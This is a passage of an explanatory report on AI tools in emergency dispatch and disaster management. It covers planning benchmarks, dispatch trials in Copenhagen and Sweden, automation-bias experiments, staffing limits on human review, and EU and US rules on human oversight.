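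Gemini was nearly perfect on single-step tasks, but only 53 to 61 percent of its four-step plans were correct, depending on the prompt. If each step succeeded independently, a 57 percent success rate, the midpoint of that range, would mean about 87 percent per step. Gemini did better than that on single-step tasks, so much of the difficulty seems to come from fitting the steps together.

The errors would also be hard for a busy reader to spot. With four of the five prompting methods, the most common first mistake in a plan was choosing the wrong tool, typically one with a similar purpose to the right one. Formatting mistakes made up at most 0.2 percent of first errors, so a wrong plan usually looked as well formatted as a correct one. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 58 to 36 percent when asked to reason step by step first, although the same request helped most of the other models. An agency that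 changes its model or prompt would therefore have to test the system again.

The strict marking may understate what the models can do, because a different plan could sometimes work as well. But the tasks were clear written descriptions, with no static, contradictory callers or failed data feeds. Chen, Yin and colleagues warn against treating the systems they tested as ready for use.

In a second test, Chen, Li and colleagues had language models estimate the daily personnel needs and cost of each of five large Californian fires in 2020. The models could consult data from nine other fires that year. The researchers compared the estimates with those from a conventional learned model and a formula based on fire intensity. On every measure, a language model had the smallest error.

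This result is weaker than it sounds. The test compared ten language models with only two baselines, so if all 12 methods were equally good, a language model would still come first about 83 percent of the time. Different language models won on different fires, but an emergency manager has to choose one before the fire starts. All ten models date from after 2020, so their training data may have included information about these fires. Newer models have since replaced them. The test also treated the number of people commanders recorded at each fire as the correct answer, but that number may be lower than what was needed when several large fires compete for crews.

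Language models have had more practical use in preparing for emergencies. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes more than a year of work with a university's emergency team to simulate an evacuation of its graduation ceremony. In the largest version, 13,000 simulated people moved about and exchanged information. The team used the results to train volunteers and revise evacuation procedures, not to forecast what a crowd would do. It also had months to compare the simulation with real events and correct it, time that a commander at a fire does not have.

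### Errors to expect during an emergency

Language models tend to fill gaps with plausible text. If an incident report has a field for the number of injured and no caller has given a number, the model may supply one anyway. The form should allow "unknown", and each statement in a summary should link to the call or log entry behind it. This makes unsourced statements easy to find, though someone still has to check that the others match their sources.

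Old data cause a different problem, because the sentence "Canyon Road is open" reads the same whether the last report came one minute ago or fifty. A model that summarises a log can easily leave out the report times. The software should keep the report time next to every fact that can change, and run its queries again just before the commander approves the plan.

A plan can also include crews that are not available. The model may copy an engine's name from an old plan, or the vehicle list may be wrong because a crew has not updated its status, as happened in London in 1992. Another dispatcher may send the engine elsewhere while the commander is reading the plan. Ordinary software can compare every vehicle in the plan with the live list and reject those already in use, but it cannot correct errors in the list.

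Sometimes two sources disagree, like the traffic map and the deputy's radio report in the canyon road example. None of the 42 transport systems that Sabir and colleagues reviewed had fully demonstrated that it could trace such a conflict to its sources, resolve it and make a better decision as a result. Until a system can do this, the plan should show both reports and leave the choice to a person.

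When several agents work in sequence, each usually treats the previous one's output as fact. A disaster-mapping test in *GeoDisaster* (2026) shows how an error can persist. At first, the agents could not retrieve valid evidence on damage. Training on examples fixed this, but the agents wrongly ranked damage by the number of buildings instead of the area they covered. Further training did not correct the error. Such a ranking would place ten damaged sheds above one damaged hospital, and the answer would look better supported than before because the evidence was now real.

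### One misheard address

Suppose a 911 caller reports a strong smell of gas and an unconscious man at 115 Mill Road. The line is poor, and the speech recognition software transcribes the address as "115 Hill Road". Both addresses exist, two kilometres apart.

| Step | Output | Why the error survives |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "115 Hill Road" | It is a real address |
| Incident report | Gas leak, one person unconscious, 115 Hill Road | The form has no field for doubt about a word |
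| Map query | A point on Hill Road | The query succeeds |
| Camera search | No visible smoke or damage | True, but of the wrong street |
| Vehicle query | Engine 4, six minutes away | Engine 4 is the closest to Hill Road |
| Procedure search | Clear everyone within 300 metres | The right procedure, centred on the wrong house |
| Drafted plan | Send Engine 4 and clear 300 metres around 115 Hill Road | All the parts agree |

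Only the first step contains a mistake. The incident commander sees a pin on the map, a travel time and the correct procedure, all consistent because they depend on the same misheard word. The commander can read the plan carefully, approve it and still send the engine to the wrong street. If Hill Road had no number 115, the map query would have failed, which could have alerted the commander to the mistake.

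A second caller might give the right address and be heard correctly. The software could treat this as a new incident and send another engine, which would help the man on Mill Road but tie up two crews. Or it could merge the calls, because both describe a gas leak and an unconscious man, and keep the first address.

The best time to catch an address error is during the call. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a trainee who asked for an address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on. The rules required the trainee to confirm the spelling, ask about cross-streets or check the address on a map. An automatic transcript will also contain an unchecked address unless the system's designers add these checks or the call-taker still makes them.

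Software could compare the address with the location of the caller's phone. If the phone is on Mill Road, a warning that it is two kilometres from the address would be more useful than any further work on the plan. The commander's screen could also have a button that replays the caller giving the address.

### Chatbots and public alerts

Many emergency managers use a language model with none of these connections. They open an ordinary chatbot, describe the situation and copy out the answer. During Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, for example, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic made by a chatbot, according to Grist. The graphic showed where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends inside some storms outside the tropics.

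Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard this account from a meteorologist in the state. She said the manager wanted people to focus on the risk to his county and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". A request for a striking picture of a local threat does not establish whether the threat exists. The manager would have needed to check the graphic against the official forecast, or ask a forecaster, before publishing it.

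Such use is probably common, though nobody seems to have measured it. Grist reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most of the other experts it consulted believe that many staff use it anyway. Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management, said that official adoption is low but that people use personal or free accounts. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster alerts at the University at Albany, often sees trainees in her classes present good alerts that they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. These experts meet many emergency managers, but their observations are little evidence of how often a chatbot's text reaches the public. Bans also have a drawback, because staff who hide their use of a chatbot are unlikely to ask a colleague to check the result.

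Officials could use help with alerts because many write one only every few years, under pressure, and leave out details they know but the public does not. The company EM1 has trained a model on Sutton's research to improve such messages. For Grist, Sutton had it rewrite a real flood alert from a county in New Mexico. The original alert misspelled "breached", told people to evacuate now and said McGee Park was open. It did not identify the sender, the location of the flood or the people who had to leave.

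The rewritten alert named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater. It left blanks for the location of the flood, the area to evacuate and the official source of updates. Leaving them blank was correct, because the original alert did not contain those facts and a guess could have sent people the wrong way. But those are the facts residents most need, and an official still has to find and enter them during the flood.

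The rewrite changed the content in two other places. It left out that the park would take recreational vehicles, which the original seems to have said, and it added the name San Juan County, which was not in the original. Sutton may have supplied the name, or the model may have inferred it. Inferring it would be risky because the San Juan River also flows through a San Juan County in Utah. Someone who read quickly and liked the clearer wording could miss both changes.

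EM1's executives say the model already writes better alerts than almost any human emergency manager. They base this claim on the company's own tests, and Sutton is not an independent judge of the model because it was built on her work. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1. They currently use the model for plans and internal preparation, and none uses it to automate extreme-weather alerts. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist he would let a chatbot draft a message but would want to control when it goes out.

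Alerting software could block a message that still has a blank in it. It cannot verify that the official has filled the blank with the right evacuation zone, so it should show the zone on a map next to the text before anyone sends it. It should also highlight every fact the model added or removed, such as the missing line about recreational vehicles, so that the official does not have to compare the two versions word by word.

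## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

An official who reviews a drafted alert or a proposed ambulance dispatch is supposed to reject the software's errors and accept its good advice. Only experiments can show whether officials do this, and emergency services have run very few. In one, Copenhagen's ambulance service tested software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

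### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says, then talk the caller through chest compressions until help arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerts from machine-learning software would help dispatchers recognise more of these cases. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far, and it displayed a warning on the dispatcher's screen if the probability passed a set threshold. Dispatchers could ignore the warning, but those who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once.

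Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them as possible cardiac arrests. It missed a quarter of the service's calls because its servers were too small and kept going down. The researchers randomised 5,242 of the flagged calls. The dispatcher saw the alert in 2,581 of these, and in the other 2,661 the software recorded it without showing it to the dispatcher. Most alerts were false. The researchers excluded those calls from the main analysis, along with repeat calls and a few other groups, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

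| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Judging from the counts, the alert's true effect on recognition could be anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The ten-point gain that the researchers designed the trial to detect is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a smaller one.

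By itself, the software flagged 85.0 percent of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests among all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. Dispatchers scored higher in the trial because it included only arrests that the software had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise. In the group with alerts, dispatchers still missed 22 arrests that the software had flagged. If dispatchers had seen and accepted every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

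### Why a good alert changed so little

False alarms are the most obvious explanation. Only 0.7 percent of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest. The software wrongly flagged just 2.6 percent of the roughly 168,000 other calls, but that still produced nearly 4,400 false alarms, compared with about 940 correct alerts. Fewer than one in five alerts were therefore correct, and people learn to give little weight to alerts that are usually wrong.

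Accepting every alert would have sent 1,519 more ambulances over the whole trial, an increase of 2.7 percent, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. A service might well consider that worthwhile. But a dispatcher in the middle of a call sees only a warning that is usually wrong, and cannot easily weigh it against 16 months of ambulance journeys. If the service wants dispatchers to accept such alerts, it has to decide this in advance and tell them. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

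The alert also gave the dispatcher no new evidence. It was based on the same conversation the dispatcher was hearing, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that it came without any explanation. When dispatchers recognised an arrest, they did so about 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so most of them were probably already close to recognising it. Alternatively, the alert may have helped but the trial could not show it, because the same dispatchers took calls in both groups. They may have learned from the alerts which phrases to listen for, which would have improved results in the group without alerts too.

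A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. The Copenhagen software often missed a cardiac arrest when the caller described the symptoms misleadingly, said that the patient was breathing normally, or faced a language barrier, according to a later analysis summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026). Those calls would probably mislead a dispatcher too.

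### The Swedish ambulance trial

Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch from January 2021 to August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. The second, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,245 occasions at two Swedish dispatch centres when one ambulance became free while several lower-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest estimated risk, and in the rest it showed nothing. The dispatcher then chose a patient after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

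The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who proved sickest when crews measured pulse, breathing and other vital signs.

| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers alone | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers who saw the software's choice | 68.3% |
| By the software, if dispatchers had always followed it | 72.2% |

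(Random choice does well because most cases involved only two patients, and ties counted as correct.)

When the dispatchers could see the software's mark, they picked its preferred patient 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent when they could not, and their median decision time was 96 seconds instead of 202. But by this measure, their overrides introduced more mistakes than they corrected. In the 19.1 percent of cases in which they overruled the software, its choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs, which accounts for the entire difference between the last two rows of the table. The dispatchers may have had reasons that vital signs don't capture, such as a patient in severe pain.

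The software also showed how confident it was. Its choice was correct in 78.5 percent of high-confidence cases and 67.4 percent of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed it equally often in both.

The result needs to be confirmed in a second trial before anyone relies on it. Spangler and colleagues ended the study before reaching their planned 1,500 cases. They warn that the main result is so close to the threshold of statistical significance that using a different random seed to fill in missing data could put it on either side. Some dispatchers may have repeated the request when the software showed them nothing. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high and have "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

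The Swedish dispatchers may have been more willing to follow the software because they had asked for its advice and following it used no extra resources, since one of the patients was getting the ambulance anyway. In Copenhagen, dispatchers received the warning unrequested during a call, and accepting it committed a doctor's vehicle that another patient might need.

### When people improve on the software

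Both trials compared people who had the software with people who did not. An agency deciding whether a person should review the software's output also needs to know how the pair compares with the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured all three. The experiments produced 370 comparisons, which the researchers converted to a common scale:

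g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

On average, people and AI together did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). If the scores follow a bell curve, the second figure puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's own results. (The full formula for g also includes a small correction for small samples.)

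The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research group. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the combination 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people scored 81 percent and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to people's ability to tell when to distrust the AI in subjects they know well. The hurricane forecasters' record loosely fits this, since they predicted storm tracks less accurately than the AI model but were competitive on wind strength.

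A reviewer can catch most of the software's errors and still make the results worse. Suppose the software gets 90 of 100 recommendations right. The reviewer corrects six of the ten errors but replaces eight of the good recommendations with something worse, leaving 88 right. At that catch rate, the reviewer improves the results only by spoiling fewer than six of the 90 good recommendations, or one in 15. An agency that counts only the errors its staff catch will miss the ones they introduce.

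The experiments did not resemble emergency work very closely. Some used doctors, but others used students or people recruited online. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, in which the combination was neither better nor worse on average.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.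 But the studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, which makes the agreement between the two analyses more convincing.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of that kind, too few to tell whether this helps. In almost all the others, the AI proposed a complete answer and a person accepted or changed it, which is also how most of the emergency tools with human approval work. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one it was associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither finding proves causation, because experiments that divide the work or explain the advice may differ from the rest in other ways.

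### Automation bias in experiments

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on incident commanders or emergency managers, so the closest evidence comes from medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other clinicians from six US health organisations 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians worked without AI on some cases, with an AI summary of the patient's information on others, and with a summary plus a recommendation on the rest.

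Clinicians made correct decisions more often with the recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI. But the difference between the two AI displays was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that recommendations are better than summaries. Some clinicians liked having a check on their judgement, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

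The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many of the clinicians had already formed a view. That timing may explain why wrong advice did so little harm. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had a much worse result. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

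| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of these images correctly. The experiment used simulated advice with a high error rate, so it measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

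In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment in radiography, participants gave a diagnosis before they saw any AI feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the feedback was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though students' accuracy fell by 9.6. If the AI were wrong one time in five, participants as a whole would still gain nearly ten points on average. The two experiments differ in more than the order of events, but a randomised study of trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, also suggests that judging first helps people resist bad advice.

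People who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice also reject more of the good advice, according to earlier studies that Mastrianni and colleagues cite. They also cite two experiments on time pressure. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time were less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In the other, participants made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's. People in a hurry seem to stay with whichever answer came first. If so, a hurried incident commander who looks at the software's map before listening to the crew on the radio would tend to keep the map's version of the fire, and one who listens to the radio first would tend to keep the crew's.

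Time pressure may also make automation bias worse without making it more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on the examination of tissue samples, pathologists under time pressure did not give in to wrong advice significantly more often, but their overall performance dropped further when they did.

Warning people that the AI can be wrong doesn't help much while they are using it. In one of the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by the proportion of dark and light cells. On the images where the AI gave wrong advice, people without AI made errors 4 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people with AI and 32 percent for people with AI who had been warned. In a second phase, the warning made more difference, with error rates of 15 percent for those who had received it and 24 percent for those who had not.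 In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users became more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice when the AI asked them to reflect on its suggestion. Showing them the AI's past performance seems to have had the opposite effect, since they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias when doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. When experts did show the bias on familiar tasks, it was weaker. But *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that overreliance increased with repeated use, and that pilots who said they would never trust AI blindly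 also rejected the idea of checking its every recommendation.

AI can also review the person's work. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of a tool for spotting collapsed lungs, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI as the second reader. A dispatch centre could similarly let the dispatcher choose first and have the software raise an alert only when its recommendation differs greatly from that choice.

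### Twelve recommendations in ten minutes

All these experiments gave people a chance to look at each case. During a large fire, a reviewer may not have one. Imagine that an operations centre receives 12 recommendations in ten minutes, each of which takes two minutes to check. One reviewer can check five. If a check finds 80 percent of errors and the reviewer picks the five at random, the share of all errors caught is:

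5/12 × 80% = 33%

The table shows how this changes with more staff, fewer recommendations, quicker checks or a better order.

| Arrangement | Checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random order | 5 of 12 | 33% |
| Two reviewers | 10 of 12 | 67% |
| Three reviewers | 12 of 12 | 80% |
| One reviewer, only six recommendations | 5 of 6 | 67% |
| One reviewer, one-minute checks that find half of the errors | 10 of 12 | 42% |
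| One reviewer, lowest-confidence recommendations first | 5 of 12 | 40% |

A second reviewer doubles the share of errors caught, but a third adds much less because only two recommendations are left to check. Halving the number of recommendations helps as much as adding a second reviewer, provided that the remaining ones aren't harder to check. If the software does this by merging neighbouring zones into one order, and each merged order takes three minutes to check, the reviewer finishes only three of the six and catches 40 percent of errors. Quick checks catch more errors than thorough ones in this example, but they would not if a one-minute check found fewer than 40 percent of errors.

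The last row uses the confidence marker from the Swedish trial, where about 60 percent of the errors were in the low-confidence half. Reviewing that half first raises the share of errors caught from 33 to only 40 percent, because the software also made many errors in high-confidence cases.

Sorting the recommendations by potential harm works much better. Suppose that four of the 12 recommendations are evacuation orders and eight concern shelter supplies, that all are equally likely to be wrong, and that a wrong evacuation order does ten times as much harm. A reviewer who checks the four evacuation orders first and then one of the others still catches a third of the errors, but the errors caught account for 68 percent of the expected harm. The agency can set this ranking before the fire, and it doesn't depend on the software detecting its own errors.

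Someone also has to decide what happens to the seven recommendations that nobody checks. If three of the 12 are wrong and the unchecked ones go out anyway, two wrong orders take effect on average. If the unchecked ones wait, a wrong order gets through about one time in four, but about five good ones are delayed. The backlog then grows by seven every ten minutes. After an hour, the reviewer would need 84 minutes to clear it, and by then most of the recommendations would be out of date.

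The 80 percent figure is optimistic for some reviewers. A single reviewer who did only as well against wrong suggestions as the highly experienced radiologists would catch 19 percent of the errors, and one who did only as well as the least experienced radiologists would catch 8 percent.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments respond to the risk of faulty software by requiring a person to oversee it. The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people generally can't do what the policies ask of them, for the kinds of reasons the experiments show. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they make it easier for an agency to adopt software it should have rejected. The agency and the public feel safer than they are, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output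 instead of the vendor or the managers who bought the software.

The operations centre with 12 recommendations shows how this could happen. If the rules require the incident commander to approve every order, all 12 go out in the commander's name, including the two wrong ones. An inquiry would find the commander's approval in the log, although the commander had time to check only five. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers "are on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was talking about reviewers of banned email accounts, who don't have to manage an emergency at the same time.

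Green wants to put the burden of proof on the institution without removing people from these decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

A defender of oversight rules could answer that emergency staff are better placed to catch mistakes than most people in the experiments. They are experts doing their own job and sometimes have information the software lacks, as London's ambulance staff did in 1992. Green himself cites frontline staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Even a reviewer who catches a third of the mistakes prevents some harm, as long as the reviewer doesn't spoil too many good recommendations. And if the law dropped the requirement before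 anything replaced it, some agencies would let the software act without review.

This is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but it doesn't justify a rule that requires only a reviewer. The Swedish dispatchers were also professionals doing their own job, and their overrides made the choices worse on the trial's own measure. Whether a particular control room does better depends on its staff, its software and how busy it is, so the agency has to measure it, as Green's first stage requires.

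An agency could measure how well reviewers catch the system's mistakes by inserting known errors into drills run at the pace of a real emergency, then counting how many the staff catch and how many good recommendations they reject. One drill gives only a rough estimate. If staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, so the agency would have to combine the results of several drills. Staff will also look harder than usual if they know a drill contains planted errors.

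Green's second stage is harder for emergency services because the software keeps changing after the public has approved it. Spangler and colleagues updated their model twice during their trial, and a county that buys its software from a company may have little say over when updates arrive. A full public review of every update would be impractical, so the approval could set a minimum catch rate and a maximum rate of wrongly rejected advice, and require the agency to repeat the drills after any update that changes what the software recommends.

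## Laws and guidance on human control of emergency AI

Green proposes requiring evidence, before an agency adopts the software, that its staff can oversee it. Neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires this, but both have rules on human oversight. The EU's rules name dispatch software and will apply to emergency services in every member state. The US rules bind only federal agencies, so they don't cover most of the people who manage emergencies in the United States.

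### How the EU's AI Act classes emergency software

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. These are legal, but their providers must manage their risks, make human oversight possible and show that they are accurate. Point 5(d) of *Annex III*, the list of high-risk uses on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or to set the order in which they go. It also covers systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The Act's preamble, on the same site, classes these systems as high-risk because they "make decisions in very critical situations for the life and health of persons".

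That wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain it with examples. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

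Under the draft, human approval does not stop a system from being high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. One of the high-risk examples is an assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and leaves the decision to the call-taker. This closely resembles the Copenhagen software.

A provider can still claim an exemption if the system does not profile people and only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improves work that a person has already finished. The amount of human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but the European Commission warns that a provider cannot qualify for the exemption simply by requiring human involvement.

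The Commission also judges linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A tool that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d). But in C2AI, which splits the work among several agents, the transcript feeds a planning agent that recommends what to send, so the whole chain would probably count as high-risk. If a call centre buys the transcription tool separately and a person copies its text into the dispatch system, the tool stays outside point 5(d), although mistaking Mill Road for Hill Road would do the same harm.

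### Four tools under the definition

The table applies the draft to four kinds of tool, as if a European agency were using them.

| Tool | Position under point 5(d) | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch planner | Clearly high-risk | Using only fixed rules written by people |
| Evacuation recommender | Doubtful | Recommending where to send crews or buses |
| Damage map | Probably outside or exempt | Ranking addresses for search teams |
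| Hurricane model | Outside | Deciding when or where to send crews |

A planner like the ones tested on Nashville and San Francisco is high-risk because it chooses which vehicle goes. The classification is a little less clear for software that only decides where idle vehicles wait. The European Commission's web page *Essential Services* classes a wildfire tool as high-risk if it clearly recommends where to allocate staff. But the page exempts a tool that prepares risk data for positioning firefighters in advance, if analysts and the commander confirm the priorities. A product that ranks fire stations by tomorrow's risk could fit either description.

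The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. London's 1992 dispatch software, whose failure is one of the best documented in this field, worked that way, so the Act would probably not cover it.

The evacuation recommender is the hardest to classify, because point 5(d) is about sending services to people and an evacuation order tells people to leave. The Commission adds that first response services may include organisations that carry out evacuations, so software that told police which zone to send buses to would probably be high-risk. Software that recommended only the order might not be. That would be odd, because a wrong evacuation order can put thousands of cars in a fire's path, while a wrong dispatch usually harms one or two callers. A package that combined evacuation orders with advice on where to send fire crews would probably be high-risk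 as a whole.

In one of its examples, the Commission exempts a tool that shows a commander where casualties are, because the tool presents facts without ranking the patients. A map showing the damage grade of every building does much the same, although a grade is a judgement and the software often gets it wrong. If the software also listed the addresses in the order search teams should visit them, it would be setting priorities and would probably lose the exemption.

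The hurricane model is easier to classify. The Commission excludes general forecasting from point 5(d), including wildfire-spread models and weather-monitoring tools. A forecasting tool is covered only if the provider specifically intends it to be used to decide when or where to send emergency services.

Because so much depends on a product's declared purpose, a company has a reason to describe a borderline product as a forecast. The Act provides a partial safeguard. If an agency chooses which crews to send using a product sold as a forecast, the agency can take on the legal duties of a provider.

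### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it is working abnormally, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

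Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. An ambulance service could let software send vehicles by itself as long as someone could monitor it, override it and stop it. The Commission's wildfire example of high-risk AI includes a tool that triggers dispatch automatically. The Act therefore seems to allow systems where a person approves or can veto each action, and possibly systems that act automatically under supervision.

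The duty on automation bias looks weak, because in the image-classification experiment a warning about AI errors made little difference while people were using the AI. The power to override is more useful, but only if the overseer has time to use it. The Act does not limit how many recommendations one person may have to review in an hour, or set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

Stopping the software safely is also difficult, because another system must be ready to take over. On the morning of 26 October 1992, London's controllers could not have switched off their software without losing track of calls, because managers had removed the paper system.

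Article 27 requires public bodies, before they first use a high-risk system, to assess how it would affect people's fundamental rights and to describe how human oversight will work. This is the closest the Act comes to the first stage of Green's proposal. But a service could describe its oversight without having tested it.

None of these duties applies yet to the systems in point 5(d). They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them by 16 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

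Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which include most dispatch software, are an exception. The 2024 text gave them until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if they didn't change. On that timetable, an ambulance service that installed a planner in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. A learned planner might have to comply sooner if a major update counted as a significant change.

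### Federal rules in the United States

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI used in the safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. As in the EU, a person's involvement does not by itself take a system out of the category.

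An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and a way to intervene, and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a way to challenge it. OMB gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and told them to stop using systems that did not comply.

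Under the memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after deciding, in writing, that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. The second reason is easiest to give in an emergency, such as when a hurricane is two days offshore and a month of tests would delay a damage map. An agency can avoid most such waivers by testing before hurricane season starts.

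Federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security has listed software that its disaster agency, FEMA, uses to grade building damage in images taken after a disaster. The grades reduce the number of buildings analysts have to review. Whether the software is high-impact depends on what happens to the buildings they don't have to review. If the grades are only used to choose which buildings analysts look at first, they are hardly the principal basis for any household's aid. But if nobody checks a house graded as undamaged, the grade may be the main reason a family gets help late.

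The National Hurricane Center is also a federal body. Its forecasters weigh several models, so no single model is obviously the principal basis of the official forecast. This claim will be harder to defend if the DeepMind model gains more weight in the blends.

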